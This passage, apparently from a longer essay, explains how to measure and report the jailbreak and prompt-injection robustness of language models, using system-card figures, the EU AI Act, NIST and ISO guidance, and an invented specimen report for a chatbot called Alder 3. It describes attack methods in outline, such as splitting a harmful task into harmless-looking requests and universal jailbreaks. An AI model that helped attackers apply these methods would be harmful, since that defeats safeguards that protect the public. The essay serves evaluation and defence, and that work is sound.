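| Prompt injection in coding (Gray Swan) | Trained attacker, 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios | Not described | Partly on | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Prompt injection in a browser (Anthropic) | 10 attempts in each of 110 scenarios | Program that checks the outcome | On | No successes |

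"Partly on" means that the classifiers that block dangerous requests were running, but the *probes*, which look for injected instructions in the material an agent reads, were not. Anthropic also reports that turning the probes on cut the success rate in the coding test to 12.80%.

The tables of prompt injection results have no confidence intervals, although Anthropic gives margins of error for plain harmful requests. Readers can calculate some of the missing intervals. On Gray Swan's benchmark, 5 of 7,124 runs succeeded, so the exact 95% interval for a single attempt is 0.02% to 0.16% if the runs are independent. They probably aren't, because they share 37 scenarios. For the coding test, readers can't calculate a proper interval without the number of successes in each scenario.

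### Which of these figures can be compared

The safest comparisons are between Claude models in the same table, because they faced the same attacker with the same budget. Even these comparisons depend heavily on the attacker. Gray Swan trained a second version of its coding attacker for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against each model with its reasoning mode on.

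| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, probes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 looked much more robust than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less robust against the newer one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing both results, since the first alone would have made Opus 5 look far better. Gray Swan trained both attackers on the same 40 scenarios it used for the test, so the attack success rates would probably be lower in new scenarios.

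The 56.87% also combines results from two models. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of the requests and accounted for all the successful attacks, so about 89% of the attacks that reached it succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. A company that plans to use the product needs the combined figure, because its staff will get the older model's answers too. A researcher who wants to know how robust Fable 5.1 is by itself needs more than the combined figure or Fable 5.1's 0%, because the classifier had already diverted the most suspicious requests, and Fable 5.1 might have failed on some of them.

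Comparisons with other developers' models are weaker evidence. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the most robust model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an ASR@15 of 9.2%, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1. Anthropic believes that Gray Swan tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. The benchmark's attacks come from public competitions like the one that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. Anthropic leaves out models that took part in a competition because they tend to do worse on its attacks, many of which people wrote for those models.

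Figures from different cards are also hard to compare. Anthropic changed its hacking test for the September card, removing two tasks, adding seven and upgrading one of the graders. It also ran the new version on three older models, which is the right way to keep a comparison valid. Gray Swan found a less visible problem in its earlier tests. Runs labelled "without thinking" had used the reasoning mode because a default setting had changed, so anyone who compared the two modes in an earlier card would have been misled.

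The definition of success can change a result just as much. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, reported 11 candidate breaks in its hacking test of Fable 5.1. After reviewing the transcripts, Anthropic counted one as permitted behaviour because the model had found and patched a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split the task into harmless-looking requests. Four of these led to a working exploit, but only with the help of a second, weaker model. The count is 11 if it includes every candidate the testers reported, 4 if attackers may use a second model, and 0 if Fable 5.1 must produce the exploit alone. The argument for 4 is that real attackers can use more than one model. The argument for 0 is that the second model did the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results unaided.

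News reports often leave out even more. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". If a "case" is one attempt, a persistent attacker could still get through.

Both the Fable 5.1 card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 report no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Readers can only weigh such a statement if they know how hard testers looked, so a report should also state the testing effort. For example, Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak in 74 hours, which gives a 95% lower limit of about 25 hours on the average time to find one, if the chance of success is the same in every hour.

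### What the law and official guidance ask for

The EU AI Act requires robustness testing but does not specify a unit of measurement or a maximum attack success rate. Since August 2025, Article 55 has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic says its compliance framework covers the code. Developers who sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each model, which can be more detailed than anything they publish.

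Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of robustness. It also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. These rules were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the supporting technical standards were not ready.

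ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks, is more technical. Part 1 (2021) surveys the available methods. Part 2 (2023) covers formal methods for proving that a network's output stays within set limits. A proof requires an exact definition of the allowed input changes, so part 2 is much more useful for image classifiers than for chatbots.

American guidance is voluntary. NIST's centre for AI standards wants evaluators to state precisely what they measured, and NIST's statistical guidance distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of questions. By that standard, a developer that reports a success rate of 56.87% should say whether the figure describes 40 particular scenarios or attacks on coding agents in general.

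### Two sets of recommendations

Researchers have gone into more detail than regulators. Chouldechova and colleagues make four recommendations, which concern the design of a test:

- Define what the test measures, for example with a probabilistic threat model.
- Compare only quantities that would support the conclusion.
- Check that a response complying with each request would really count as harmful.
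- Report the judge's errors separately for each model and attack, and correct for them if they differ.

Nguyen and colleagues focus on the records another researcher would need to check or repeat the work. They ask testers to keep every prompt and response in order, including failed calls, retries and outputs that the judge could not interpret. Testers should also record why each search stopped, who labelled the responses, and whether the labellers knew which model and attack produced them.

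The two lists overlap on success criteria, baselines and judges, but they guard against different mistakes. A team could document every setting, as Nguyen and colleagues ask, and still compare the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt, which Chouldechova and colleagues would reject. A team could also define its quantities perfectly but run the attack only once, and so not know how much the result varies. Chouldechova and colleagues say they are mainly concerned with validity and leave this variation aside. Nguyen and colleagues want testers to repeat the complete run, because a run that collects 100 answers to each request is still a single test.

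Nguyen and colleagues also ask for a judge's stability to be checked by having it judge the same responses again and by making changes that shouldn't matter, such as different formatting. They recommend that the final judge be independent of any model that guided the attack. Both teams want a baseline of repeated plain requests, and Chouldechova and colleagues suggest Best-of-N as a tougher baseline.

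Nguyen and colleagues did not meet their own standard. They ran the full experiment only once, did not validate the judge, and used the same model to guide some attacks and to judge the results. They acknowledge all this and claim no statistical significance. Their shortfall suggests that the list is demanding for a small team, although much of it takes little effort if testers save the records from the start.

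Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only looks for examples of failure. One working jailbreak proves that a weakness exists, without an estimand or interval. The requirements apply once someone turns the results into a rate and compares it with another rate.

Neither list includes how often the model refuses harmless requests, or which model answered when a system can switch between several. Anthropic reports both for some of its tests. The lists also omit any advance statement of what result would change the developer's decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes this complaint about Anthropic's biology tests, where scores rose but it was unclear how high they had to go to trigger the next set of precautions.

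### A specimen report

The report below combines these recommendations. The chatbot, Alder 3, and all its results are invented.

| Item | Entry | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Alder 3, build 3.1.4, temperature 1.0, request filter on, no fallback model, October 5–16, 2026 | Another version or set-up may behave differently |
| Threat model | An outsider who can send English text but cannot see inside the system | The results apply only to this kind of attacker |
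| Goals | 200 requests for help with fraud or malware, a random sample from a list of 2,000; two reviewers checked each against the company's policy | Random sampling supports claims about the full list, and the check removes harmless requests |
| Automated attack | A program that randomly rewords each request, with 100 attempts per goal | Readers can repeat the test and compare budgets |
| Success | A person confirms that the response gives usable help | A response can avoid refusing and still be useless |
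| ASR, with 95% intervals | ASR@1: 2.0% (1.0% to 3.0%); ASR@10: 8.5% (5.3% to 11.7%); ASR@100: 18.0% (13.3% to 23.9%) | Readers can choose the budget that fits their own threat model |
| Plain requests | ASR@1: 0.5%; ASR@100: 6.0% | This shows how much the rewording adds to simple repetition |
| Judge error | The automated judge flagged 700 of 20,000 responses, and people confirmed 400. They found no successes in a random 1,000 of the rest | Readers can estimate how many successes the judge missed |
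| Expert search | Two of five experts found a universal jailbreak, after 14 and 33 hours. Three stopped at 40 hours without one | The failed searches count as "more than 40 hours" |
| Harmless requests | Alder 3 refused 24 of 600, or 4.0% (2.7% to 5.9%) | A model that refuses everything would otherwise look perfect |
| Check on the attack | The program found a planted weakness in a reference model in 9 of 10 runs | A low success rate means little if the attack is faulty |
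| Release limit | The company set a maximum ASR@100 of 25% before the test | Nobody can move the limit after seeing the result |
| Not tested | Prompt injection, images, other languages, and the version that blocks the two experts' jailbreaks | Readers might otherwise assume that the model passed |

The intervals treat the 200 goals, not the 20,000 attempts, as the sample.

The line on judge error matters more than the intervals. With no successes among the 1,000 unflagged responses checked, the 95% upper limit on the share of unflagged responses that were successes is 0.3%, or about 58 of 19,300. Counting these 58 as successes would raise ASR@1 only from 2.0% to 2.3%. But if each belonged to a different goal that the attacker otherwise never achieved, the number of achieved goals would rise from 36 to 94, and ASR@100 from 18% to 47%.

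So the company can't yet claim that Alder 3 is within its limit, even though the whole interval for ASR@100 is below 25%. If people read 5,000 unflagged responses and found no successes, the worst case for these 200 goals would fall to 24%. Readers of a report that gave only "18%, with an interval of 13.3% to 23.9%" would not have learned of the problem.

The expert search revealed a more serious weakness than any of the automated attacks. If a universal jailbreak has to work on at least 75% of the goals, someone who knows one of the two methods can achieve at least 75%, while the 18% applies only to people who use the rewording program. The report's summary should therefore begin with the experts' result. Their searches took 167 hours in total and produced two successes, or one per 84 hours on average. Because there were only two successes, the 95% interval for that average is wide, from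 about 23 to 690 hours, assuming a constant chance of success. Basing a release limit on the automated attack alone was a poor choice because it leaves out the experts' result.

### The costs of disclosure

A full record of the Alder 3 test would contain two universal jailbreaks and 400 usable answers about fraud and malware, and publishing it would help criminals. Anthropic's cards describe types of attack and give counts without printing the attacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is public only in redacted form and includes a section on the scope of the redactions.

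Most of the data readers need for the statistics is harmless to publish, however. A developer could leave out the prompts and responses and publish a file with one row per attempt, giving the goal number, the category of harm, the attempt number, the model that answered, and the verdicts of the judge and any human reader. Readers could then draw the ASR@N curve, calculate intervals that account for repeated attempts, and compare two models goal by goal. With such a file, they could have answered most of the statistical questions that the Fable 5.1 card leaves open, including how the successes were spread across the 40 coding scenarios.

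Such a file doesn't let readers check whether the goals were really harmful or the verdicts right. Someone outside the company has to read the text to check that. Nguyen and colleagues want testers to preserve the information an audit needs while handling sensitive outputs with care, and the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark paper suggests giving qualified auditors controlled access. The auditors should be free to publish their own count of successes. In the Trajectory Labs case, the testers' count differed from Anthropic's, and readers can see this only because Anthropic chose to report both.

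Security rules can also limit what outsiders can test. Anthropic now requires external evaluations to run with its blocking classifiers on, because its models have become more capable. This reduces the risk that someone will use a tester's account to get dangerous help, and it produces results closer to what users experience. But it also prevents outside testers from measuring how robust the model is without the classifiers. A report should state this restriction, since readers may otherwise take an outside test as evidence about the model alone.

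The public version should name the broad categories of attack that nobody tested, such as attacks in other languages or through images, because a buyer has no other way to learn that they were untested. The list might show criminals where to look, but they can already try such attacks themselves. A regulator or trusted evaluator can have the details.

The other cost is labour. The Alder 3 test needed 40,000 responses, including those to plain requests. If each had about 200 tokens of input and 500 of output, they would cost about $860 at Anthropic's prices for Fable 5.2. At two minutes each, people would need about 57 hours to read the 1,700 responses they checked in the rewording test, and 190 hours if they read 5,000 unflagged ones. The expert search took another 167 hours. Large developers can easily afford this for a major release, but a small company might not.

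A small company could leave out the expert search and list it under "not tested". It could also use fewer goals and accept wider intervals. It has no good reason to leave out the version, the number of attempts or the definition of success, because writing these down takes almost no effort and the success rate is close to meaningless without them.
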